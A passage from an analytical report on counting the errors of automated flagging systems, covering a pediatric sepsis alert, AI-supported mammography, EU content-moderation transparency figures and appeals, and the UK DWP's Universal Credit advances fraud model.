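Missed cases are much harder to estimate when the condition is rare. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers 331,061 emergency visits by children after a hospital system introduced alerts, and only 1,114 (0.34%) involved sepsis. Suppose the software flagged 10,000 visits and caught half of the sepsis cases. The other 557 would be among the 321,061 unflagged visits, or about one in 576. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged visits would probably contain three or four. If the hospital found three, the 95% interval for recall would run from 28% to 85%, which is too wide to be much use.

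The sample size needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{d^2\,m}$$

where $m$ is the share of unflagged cases that are misses and $d$ is the acceptable margin of error, as a fraction of the number of misses. For a margin of 20%, the sample has to contain about 96 misses, however rare they are. In Houston, this would take about 4,200 checks. In the children's example, it would take about 55,000. (The true figure is nearer 47,000, because the sample would be a large part of the whole.)

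With so many checks, even a few mistakes by the experts can distort the count of missed cases. If they wrongly diagnosed sepsis in only 0.2% of the healthy children, they would add about 110 false misses to the 96 real ones, so every apparent miss needs a second opinion.

A hospital can reduce the work by checking more of the cases where misses are likely, such as scores just below the threshold or children who came back within a few days. Each group then needs its own weight in the estimate. The hospital still has to check some of the cases where misses are unlikely. If that group contained 289,000 visits and a sample of 5,000 turned up no misses, the group could still contain up to about 170 misses.

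An operator that can't do enough checks to get a precise estimate should still publish the wide interval. If the row is left blank, readers may think the system misses nothing, whereas "between 28% and 85%" shows them how uncertain the estimate is.

### Counting missed cancers in Sweden

Breast cancer screening offers another way to count misses, because an overlooked cancer will often grow until someone finds it. Doctors call a cancer found between a clear screening result and the next appointment an *interval cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used these cancers to judge an AI system in a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

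In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each image for risk and used the score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then followed the women for two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers. The number found at screening follows from those and the published recall:

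| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of misses. Some grow so fast that they weren't visible at the screening, and some overlooked cancers grow so slowly that they don't appear within two years. A hospital that simply introduced AI and counted its interval cancers would struggle to separate these effects from the software's. The trial assigned women to groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of fast and slow cancers. Any difference too large to be chance must come from how radiologists read the images.

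The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but it is not yet established that the software caused the reduction. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction would have to be much larger, with about 1.2 million women.

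The improvement in recall was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret. Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups should have had similar total numbers of cancers, but the AI group had about 420 and the control group 355. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them raises recall without reducing the number of interval cancers. If the AI group had the same cancer rate as the control group, its 82 interval cancers would imply a recall of 77%, only about three percentage points above the control group's.

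Finding those extra cancers may still be valuable. Lund University describes them as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and earlier treatment may help some of the women who had them. Other women may have had a cancer that would never have caused them problems. Two years of follow-up can't show how many women were in each group.

Differences in follow-up time also affect comparisons of recall between studies. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. Recall was 54% for the AI and 44% for the first radiologist to read each image. Both are far below the Swedish figures, but the British study's detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with seven or eight in Sweden.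 The women and the screening programmes differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the extra 15 months of follow-up, which gave more cancers time to appear and count as missed.

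## Using appeals and reversals as evidence of error: content moderation

Unlike a hospital, which usually finds out eventually whether a patient had sepsis, a social media platform has no independent record of whether a post it removed had broken the rules. Outsiders therefore tend to judge moderation by how many users appeal and how many win. In the EU, users contested about 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The share of all removals that were wrong could be much lower or much higher than 30%.

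### From a post to an outside appeal

On a large platform, software checks posts against the platform's rules, and users can report posts that it misses. Software or a human moderator then decides whether to remove a post, restrict it (for example, by showing it to fewer people), or suspend the account. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, the platform must send the affected user a *statement of reasons*. The user can appeal to the platform, and then to an independent dispute body.

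People can also appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported. These appeals reveal misses when they succeed, while successful appeals against removals reveal false positives.

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes two sets of public figures produced under the DSA. Platforms send each statement of reasons, without personal details, to a public Transparency Database. They also publish transparency reports with totals, and platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU must do so at least every six months.

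Early transparency reports were hard to compare. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, each platform interpreted the requirements differently, and the figures within a report were often unrelated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore introduced a common template. Large platforms first used it for the second half of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The categories now match those in the database, which allows "consistency checks across the two DSA transparency tools at scale", according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

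The template covers much of the stage table from earlier in this report:

| Stage | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Scored | Nothing |
| Flagged | Notices of illegal content, and the number of items they mention |
| Acted on | Decisions by type of violation and restriction, and how many involved only software |
| Contested | Complaints, by type of decision |
| Reversed | Decisions upheld, partly reversed or reversed, by the platform and by outside bodies |
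| Confirmed right or wrong | Accuracy and precision of automated removals |
| Missed | Recall |

It has no row for how many posts the software checked, or how many it flagged that led to no action. The complaint figures also combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so a reader can't tell which get reversed more often. Each report counts reversals in the half-year they were made, so some of them concern removals from the previous half-year.

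### Two official counts of the same decisions

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, carried out the consistency check that the template made possible. They collected all 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. The largest group by far consists of decisions that a platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms and conditions. The two counts should roughly agree:

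| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| YouTube (ads) | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
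| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The report's and the database's counts are fairly close for four platforms if YouTube's ads are treated separately. For YouTube's user content, the report has about 176 times as many decisions as the database, so the appeal rate depends heavily on which count is used. If 100,000 YouTube users had appealed, that would be 59% of the decisions in the database but 0.3% of those in the report.

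For decisions that followed a notice of illegal content, the database sometimes has a higher count than the platform's own report. Snapchat has 1,755,538 in the database and 2,961 in its report. It may have classified the same decisions differently in the two places, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even if all 1.76 million were own-initiative decisions, the database would have about 2.4 million of that type, compared with 19.8 million in the report.

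Some of the gaps may be legitimate, because the DSA doesn't require statements of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam. A platform that counts spam removals in its report would show more decisions there than in the database. Late submissions are a less likely cause. TikTok typically took 17.6 days to send a statement and X took 30.9, but a steady delay moves some decisions out of the half-year and others into it. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or processes produce the two sets of figures. The researchers rated X's database entries 1 out of 5 for quality, the lowest score, and its report 4.67, which tied for the highest.

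The two sources also differ on how much moderation was automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements of reasons as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it usually acted on the day the content appeared.

Even the number of users can be unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. On 1 April, Snap, which owns Snapchat, replaced its February report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), so anyone quoting Snap's figures should say which version they used.

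### How YouTube can be 98.9% accurate and miss almost everything

The template's figures for accuracy, precision and recall look more directly useful. Trujillo and colleagues list them for each platform, and some of the combinations are strange. YouTube reports 98.9% accuracy for user content but 0.15% recall. Facebook reports 100% accuracy and 52% recall.

Accuracy can be high when recall is terrible if very few of the posts break the rules. The three figures together show how few. If $A$ is accuracy, $p$ is precision, $r$ is recall and $b$ is the share of posts that break the rules, then the misses make up $b(1-r)$ of all posts and the wrong flags make up $br(1-p)/p$. Together they must equal the share that the system got wrong, $1-A$, so:

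$$b = \frac{1-A}{(1-r) + r(1-p)/p}$$

The last column applies this formula to the published figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
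| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

(YouTube gave ranges instead of single values, so its figures here are presumably midpoints. Facebook and Instagram must have rounded their accuracy up to 100%, since both miss some violations.)

Out of a million items that users post on YouTube, about 10,800 would break the rules. The software would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag two or three others.

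YouTube probably based those figures on one narrow tool, measured against all the violations on the site, rather than on the system that does most of the removals. The figures imply that the software flags about 19 items per million. YouTube reported 30 million own-initiative decisions on user content in six months. If software made even a tenth of those decisions alone, at that rate it would have had to check about 160 billion items, or more than 300 for each of YouTube's monthly users in the EU.

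TikTok seems to have done almost the opposite. It can't have measured a normal mix of posts, because 96% of them would have to break its rules. It may have used posts that software or users had already picked out as suspicious. If so, its recall of 94% leaves out violations nobody noticed, and doesn't show that TikTok misses fewer violations than Facebook does. By the same arithmetic, TikTok's software flagged more than half of the posts in the set that broke no rules.

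Snapchat's accuracy figure is too low to describe the same posts as its precision and recall figures. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy would be at least about 89%, whatever share of the posts broke the rules. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems or measured each figure on different data.

The template makes this confusion likely because it includes accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". The software flagged everything in that group, so recall would always be 100%, and accuracy would equal precision. To report any other result, a platform has to add posts that the software left up, and the template doesn't specify which ones. The template also includes a breakdown by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave one by country and Pinterest gave none.

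Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, called the earlier figures published under this part of the DSA "essentially meaningless". That still seems right for comparing recall between platforms. The precision figures may be more useful, because precision depends only on the flagged posts, but a reader needs to know how the platform sampled and checked those posts.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

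The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30% of these, or almost 50 million. The Commission doesn't give the total number of decisions alongside these figures, so readers can't calculate what share users contested.

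Suppose that a platform removes a million posts and users appeal against 1% of the removals. The platform reverses 3,000 of these 10,000 decisions and upholds 7,000. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, nobody has checked the other 990,000 removals. If they were all right, only the 3,000 reversed removals were wrong, an error rate of 0.3%. If they were all wrong, the total is 993,000, or 99.3%. In general, if users appeal against a share $a$ of removals and win a share $v$ of the appeals, the error rate $e$ lies in this range:

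$$av \;\le\; e \;\le\; av + (1-a)$$

The width of the range is $1-a$, the share of removals that nobody contested, so more appeals at the same appeal rate would not narrow it.

The extremes are unrealistic, but choosing a figure between them requires an assumption about who appeals. If users whose posts broke no rules are $k$ times as likely to appeal as other users, the error rate is:

$$e = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)k}$$

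The table compares the 30% reversal rate with that of US Medicare Advantage insurers. KFF found that patients or doctors appealed against 11.5% of these insurers' refusals to authorise treatment in 2024, and that 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

| People with a good case are... | Error rate if 30% of appeals succeed | Error rate if 80.7% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| half as likely to appeal | 46% | 89% |
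| equally likely | 30% | 81% |
| four times as likely | 10% | 51% |
| ten times as likely | 4% | 29% |

People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, because they expect to win. But many may not know that they can appeal, or may not think a deleted comment is worth the trouble. Professional spammers might ignore every removal or automatically contest them all.

The Medicare figures are much stronger evidence of a problem. Without an assumption about who appeals, they are consistent with an error rate from 9% to 98%. Even if patients with a good case were ten times as likely to appeal as other patients, 29% of refusals would be wrong. These rates may overstate insurers' mistakes, because a doctor may send in new documents with an appeal, and the insurer might then approve a request that it had been right to refuse on the original evidence. That refusal still delayed the patient's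 treatment, but the fault may lie with the paperwork rather than the insurer's judgment.

A platform can also change its reversal rate without making better decisions. If it adds a one-click appeal button, more people with weak cases will probably appeal, and the reversal rate will fall. If it hides the button, the rate may rise, but there will be fewer reversals per removal. Reviewers who repeat the original mistake lower both figures.

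Appeals can still give a warning when something changes. Davy reports that in late 2024 the number of posts Meta acted against for nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy concludes that Meta was probably blocking more innocent posts, which seems reasonable. It is less clear that the share of wrong actions increased, because actions and successful appeals both roughly doubled.

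### Disputes that end without a review

An outside body removes one of these problems, because the platform no longer judges its own decisions. But the people who use it are an even smaller and less typical group. Appeals Centre Europe is a certified dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, and about 12,400 of them were eligible.

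The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Its decisions fall into three groups:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default, without a review | 7,378 | 72% |

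The Centre emphasises that it overturned 59% of the decisions it was able to review. This is fairer than saying that users won 88% of cases, because the higher figure includes default decisions. Those show that platforms often failed to send the evidence, but not whether they had been right about the content, so they are unresolved outcomes like those in the section on gunshot detection. The platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% to 88% of all 10,285 cases.

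How often the Centre could review a case depended heavily on what the platform had done:

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre can view a post that is still online by following the user's link, but after a removal or suspension it depends on the platform to supply the content. Meta received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram and, according to the Centre, supplied the content in fewer than 100.

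The Centre says that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to send the content, and that some claim they can't find it. Sometimes there may also be no relevant post to send. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but platforms had banned most of these accounts for breaking rules about accounts rather than for hate speech or nudity. Whatever the reason, we can infer little from the 35% about the thousands of suspensions that the Centre couldn't review, because the platforms' choices or record-keeping determined which cases it saw.

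In the best-known result, the Centre reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 1,006 of them, or 70%. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. The Centre decided these cases on the merits, so the default problem doesn't apply. The reversals are good evidence that at least 1,006 posts the Centre considers hate speech stayed up after someone reported them.

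But they don't show that platforms wrongly reject 70% of all reports of hate speech. Organisations that monitor online hate brought many of the cases, and they had reason to choose clear ones. The Centre overturned 84% of the reviewed decisions that the Slovak group digiQ contested, compared with 64% for the Polish association NEVER AGAIN. After a football match in March 2026, another organisation submitted hundreds of racist posts, and the Centre overturned all 20 of the decisions it had reviewed by the time of its report. To estimate how often platforms wrongly reject reports, someone would have to check a random sample of rejected reports.

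The Centre's rulings are not binding, so a platform can leave its decision in place even after the Centre overturns it. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings in cases from three civil society groups, and knows of only "a handful" that the platforms carried out. A stage table therefore needs separate counts for decisions that an outside body overturned and decisions that the platform then changed. The DSA template includes the percentage of outside bodies' rulings that platforms implemented.

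### Checking a random sample of removals

Appealed removals may not be representative of all removals. A platform can avoid this problem by having people review a random sample of all its removals again, whether or not users appealed them. If the error rate were 10%, a sample of 1,000 would estimate it to within about two percentage points, however many posts the platform had removed.

In 2019, independent experts recommended that Facebook publish precision and recall, and warned against using reversal rates as the only public measure of accuracy. Davy complained that Meta, Facebook's owner, still hadn't published these figures, but it has since published precision figures. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content the company acted against, and that two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements. The company then calculates a 95%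 interval. The measure covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. An error rate of 9% would be consistent with a reversal rate of 30% if users with a good case were a little over four times as likely to appeal as others.

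Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Dividing by all content is like dividing a police camera's false alerts by all the faces that pass it. The result measures the risk to the average post, but a user whose post has just been removed will care more about the one-in-ten figure. The 0.1% could also be a very large number of mistakes, since users produced "hundreds of billions" of posts and other items that quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

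The number of mistakes can also change sharply when a summary rate doesn't. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) notes that a bug briefly more than doubled wrong removals in late 2025, but the share of content wrongly removed over the whole quarter remained below 0.1%.

Meta estimates the number of wrong removals using the method in its *False Positive Volume* (2025). It measures precision separately for each type of violation, multiplies each error rate by the number of removals, and adds up the results. Suppose a platform removes 200 million posts as spam with a precision of 95%, and 8 million for inciting violence with a precision of 70%. It has wrongly removed 10 million posts as spam and 2.4 million for incitement. Overall precision is 94%, but applying that figure to the incitement removals would give only about 480,000 mistakes, a fifth of the real number. The incitement mistakes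 may matter more than the spam ones, since they can include news reports and political speech.

Meta's figures show lower error rates in Europe than worldwide. In the DSA reports for the second half of 2025, precision was 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram, so 3–4% of flags were wrong, compared with about 10% of removals worldwide. Both sets of figures could be correct, because the DSA figures cover only automated moderation in the EU. For the same reason, the DSA figures shouldn't be quoted as estimates of Meta's overall error rate.

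Random re-review has a weakness too, because its results depend on the reviewers. Meta also checks samples of what people see to estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules, which is a useful measure of misses. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. If so, the estimate rose by about half without any real change in what users saw.

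The reviewers also work for Meta and apply Meta's rules, so their labels can't show whether an outsider would agree. Appeals Centre Europe could help by reviewing a random sample of removals as well as the disputes users bring. The platform would have to supply the posts, which often doesn't happen under the current system.

### Reports of suspected child abuse material

Wrong flags can do much more harm when a platform passes them to the police. US platforms report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's tipline, which makes the reports available to police forces in the US and abroad. Meta says Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million reports in the third quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth. About 2 million of the fourth-quarter reports were about photos or videos that users had shared, and over 660,000 were about inappropriate contact with children, such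 as an adult asking a child for sexual images.

The increase could be due to more abuse, better detection or a change in how the company groups its reports. Neither of Meta's announcements gives the number of people reported, the share of reports that software sent without human review, or the number of reports that led to an investigation. The published counts stop when the reports leave the platform, so they don't cover the next stage, when people outside it can judge whether the reports were right.

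Police forces could supply the next count by publishing how many reports they received and how many described a crime. The remaining reports would not all be mistakes, because some images may be illegal in the US but legal elsewhere, and some reports may contain too little information to identify a suspect or establish what happened. As with gunshots, police would need to separate wrong reports from ones they couldn't resolve. They would also need to count the people reported, because several platforms may report the same person.

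Appeals can't fill this gap. A user may learn that a platform has closed their account without knowing that it also reported them to the police, and the report stands even if they win the account back. The most useful change would be for police to send each case's outcome back to NCMEC under the original report number. NCMEC could then publish how many of each platform's reports police had confirmed, rejected or left unresolved, without identifying anyone.

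## Following a fraud flag to its effect on a person: benefit payments

A social media platform cannot track a case after it reports someone to the police. A benefits agency can follow its own fraud flags much further, because it also decides whether to pay. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud among people who need money urgently. The department has published some of the counts needed to see what happens to these people.

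### From a request to a payment

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, wait five weeks for their first payment. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) calls this wait "a major driver of debt and food bank use". To cover the wait, claimants can ask for an *advance* of up to their estimated first payment. They repay it through deductions over up to 24 months, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons written question 27326* (2026).

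DWP describes the model in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), and in a later transparency record with the same title. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. It estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent, and DWP refers the high-risk ones to an official, who looks at the available information and approves or refuses the advance. Someone who is refused can appeal or ask again, and their main Universal Credit claim continues separately. Most requests that DWP does not refer lead to payment on the same day.

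| Stage | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Requests scored | none from DWP |
| Flagged as high risk | none |
| Flagged, then refused | about 2,300 a year |
| Flagged, then paid | none, but the median delay was one day |
| All advances paid, 2024–25 | 1.4 million, worth £0.8 billion |

Over three years, officials refused around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. These figures come from *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official. For *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) asked DWP whether the model had saved more than it cost, and DWP didn't say.

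Trendall also points out that 2,300 refusals a year is less than 0.2% of the advances paid. This shows that the model rarely leads to a refusal, but it doesn't measure the model's precision, which is how often its flags are right. Calculating precision requires the number of requests flagged or the share of them refused, and the 2025 assessment includes neither.

### Testing the 2.9 claim

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent requests than a randomly sampled control group. Ministers and press officers have repeated this as "three times".

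The sample is unusual because, according to the assessment, DWP combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", and officials decide on all of them. DWP then divides the refusal rate among flagged requests by the refusal rate in the sample.

Write $h$ for the share of high-risk requests that officials refuse and $l$ for the share of low-risk ones. If half the sample is high-risk and half is low-risk, its refusal rate is the average of the two, so:

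$$\text{ratio} = \frac{h}{(h+l)/2} = \frac{2h}{h+l} \le 2$$

The ratio reaches two only if officials refuse no low-risk requests. On this reading, a ratio of 2.9 is impossible unless the high-risk requests in the sample happened to have a much lower refusal rate than high-risk requests in general.

"Equal proportions" could also mean that DWP samples the same fraction of each group, such as one in every 100 high-risk requests and one in every 100 low-risk ones. The sample then has the same mix as all requests. If the model flags a share $q$ of them:

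$$\text{ratio} = \frac{h}{qh + (1-q)l} \le \frac{1}{q}$$

Now 2.9 is possible as long as the model flags no more than about 34% of requests. This is probably what DWP meant. (It could also have taken half from each group and then weighted the results to match the real mix, but the assessment doesn't mention any weighting.)

On this second reading, the claim means that a flagged request is 2.9 times as likely as an average one to end in refusal. The refusal rates could be 29% for flagged requests and 10% overall, or 0.29% and 0.1%. Officials would approve 71 of every 100 flagged requests in the first case and nearly all of them in the second. DWP must know both rates, because it divided one by the other.

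If a refusal counts as a true case, the model's recall is the share of requests it flags multiplied by the ratio of 2.9. A model that flags 1% of requests therefore catches only 2.9% of those that officials would refuse if they checked every request.

### How many requests the model flags

The published figures don't give the number of flags, but they imply that the model flagged at most about 4% of all requests. This limit follows from an incidental detail in the age comparison. The model was 49 times as likely to flag claimants aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44. Since it can't have flagged more than 100% of the older group, it flagged at most about 2% of the younger one. It was at most 2.8 times as likely to flag the remaining age groups as the 35-to-44s, who made the most requests.

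The table below assumes that DWP scored 1.4 million requests, that officials refused 2,300 of those flagged, and that the 2.9 ratio is right on the second reading:

| Flagged in a year | Share of flags refused | Flagged, then approved | Requests officials would refuse if they checked all | Share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 46% | 2,700 | 222,000 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 12% | 17,700 | 56,000 | 4% |
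| 50,000 | 5% | 47,700 | 22,000 | 10% |

The first row is hard to believe. The average advance is about £570, so 222,000 bad requests would be worth £127 million, but DWP estimates that it loses at most £60 million a year to fraud and error on advances. Staying within that estimate requires at least about 10,000 flags, and the 4% limit allows up to 56,000. Officials would then have refused between 4% and 22% of flagged requests and approved between 8,000 and 54,000 a year.

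The lower limit on flags is the weaker of the two, because DWP has other fraud checks that may stop many requests the model misses. The total of 1.4 million is also uncertain, because it counts advances paid rather than requests scored. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* puts the number scored at almost a million a year, which would change the range for refusals to roughly 6–30%. Either way, most people the model flagged probably got their advance, and the model flagged no more than about 12% of the requests that officials would have refused.

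That need not make the model useless, since it is one of several checks and delays most of the people it flags by a day. But it weakens DWP's statement that the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud. Schofield's letter gives estimates for that fraud of £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap so much that fraud might have risen. Schofield also told MPs that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure exactly what share of requests are fraudulent. The refusal rate in the control sample would be a useful but imperfect substitute.

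There may be newer figures. In September 2026, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about an "effectiveness assessment" of the model. Trendall had reported that this assessment would cover the retraining DWP promised in 2025. The letter is a good place to start looking for the number of flags needed to update the calculations above.

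### What a refusal proves

So far, this section has used refusal as a proxy for fraud. DWP also does this, counting every flagged request that an official refuses as a "correct referral" and describing such requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent".

This is weak confirmation, because the official usually decides within about a day from the information available, and no court or investigator tests whether the applicant meant to deceive anyone. An honest person who can't prove their identity in time may look much like a fraudster. DWP's rules allow for this, since an applicant who is refused an advance can still be entitled to Universal Credit.

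The department's wider fraud statistics also use a low standard. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP classes an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information and there is "a suspicion of fraudulent intent". If DWP believes there was no such intent, it counts the overpayment as claimant error. On this basis, it classed £6.8 billion as fraud and £2.0 billion as claimant error in 2025–26.

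Officials can also repeat the same mistake across many cases. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Schofield told MPs that DWP had given its staff incorrect guidance on carers' earnings since 2015. He thought this had affected about 26,000 people, and that finding them would require checking up to 200,000 cases. A statistic that assumed officials' decisions were right would have counted the wrong decisions about these people as correct.

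DWP's best safeguard against this kind of error is blind referral. DWP sends officials a mixture of flagged requests and control cases, without giving them a risk score or telling them that the model made the referral, so they can't refuse a request just because the model flagged it. If they still refuse flagged requests more often than the others, the flags must be related to something that officials would object to on their own. DWP can also use the low-risk cases in the mixture to estimate how many cases the model misses, as a hospital can by checking patients who had no alert.

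But blinded officials can still be wrong. Suppose they refuse every fraudulent request and mistakenly refuse 3% of honest ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 flagged requests are fraudulent, they correctly refuse those 1,000 and wrongly refuse 270 of the other 9,000, so 21% of the "confirmed" cases involve innocent people. Because DWP trained the model on past outcomes, it could also learn to flag the kind of honest applicant whom officials tend to refuse. Each new wrongful refusal would then be recorded as a correct referral.

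DWP could use records it already holds to check whether people it refused an advance went on to receive Universal Credit on the same details. If someone did, the refusal was probably a mistake.

### Harm that an error count leaves out

Two systems with the same number of wrong flags can do very different amounts of harm, depending on when payments stop. The advances model holds up payment until an official has checked the request. For Universal Credit more generally, DWP no longer pauses claims during AI fraud checks, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us called the change a "positive step" in Big Issue, but still worried about pressure on claimants to respond quickly to investigators. A change like this can prevent most of the harm from wrong flags without making the model more accurate.

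The median flagged and approved advance arrived one day after the request, compared with the same day for requests that no fraud check had flagged. This is good evidence that most people in the group did not wait long. However, the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. It would still be one day if one person in ten waited a fortnight. It also excludes anyone wrongly refused, who may have waited the full five weeks for a first payment.

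Multiplying the number of people by the days each one waits gives a rough total of days without money. If officials approve 17,700 flagged requests a year after a day's delay each, the total is 17,700 days. If an agency wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people for a month, the total is 30,000. One person going a month without money is also worse than thirty people each waiting a day, because rent falls due and savings run out.

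The effect on debt is harder to assess for advances than for other benefits, because an advance is itself a debt. CPAG reports that nearly a third of households on Universal Credit are repaying an advance. Someone wrongly refused an advance will owe DWP less later, but may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher cost. DWP rightly points out that stopping an incorrect advance spares the claimant from repaying it.

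The effort needed to prove innocence rarely appears in statistics. Big Brother Watch describes a man who said that the demands for evidence during a review of his Universal Credit claim put him under serious "psychological strain". *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, December 2026) describes a woman whose claim DWP had reviewed several times, although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. A count of reviews would not distinguish her from several people who had each been reviewed once.

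These were reviews of existing claims, not requests for advances, and individual accounts don't show how common such experiences are. Their frequency will matter more if AI selects more of the claims for review. Big Brother Watch expects DWP to review more than two million Universal Credit recipients by the end of the decade, and *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department is testing a new model to choose them.

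An agency could record all of this by adding a few rows to its stage table:

| Effect on the person | What to count |
|---|---|
| Payment | People whose money stopped before the check, after it, or not at all |
| Delay | Median wait and the wait of the slowest tenth, including people still waiting |
| Debt | Money demanded, penalties added, and money later refunded |
| Effort | Documents requested, and days from the first request to being cleared |
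| Repetition | People flagged more than once without any fault being found |

### Three flags that went further

The next three cases involve different kinds of software, but in each, the harm became visible only when somebody counted what happened after the flag.

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent, and DWP has used a risk score to choose claims for local councils to review. Big Issue reports that the system led to 200,000 people being "wrongly investigated". Big Brother Watch used freedom of information requests to obtain DWP's count of finished reviews that found nothing to correct. Roughly two-thirds of the reviews over three years had found that the claim was right.

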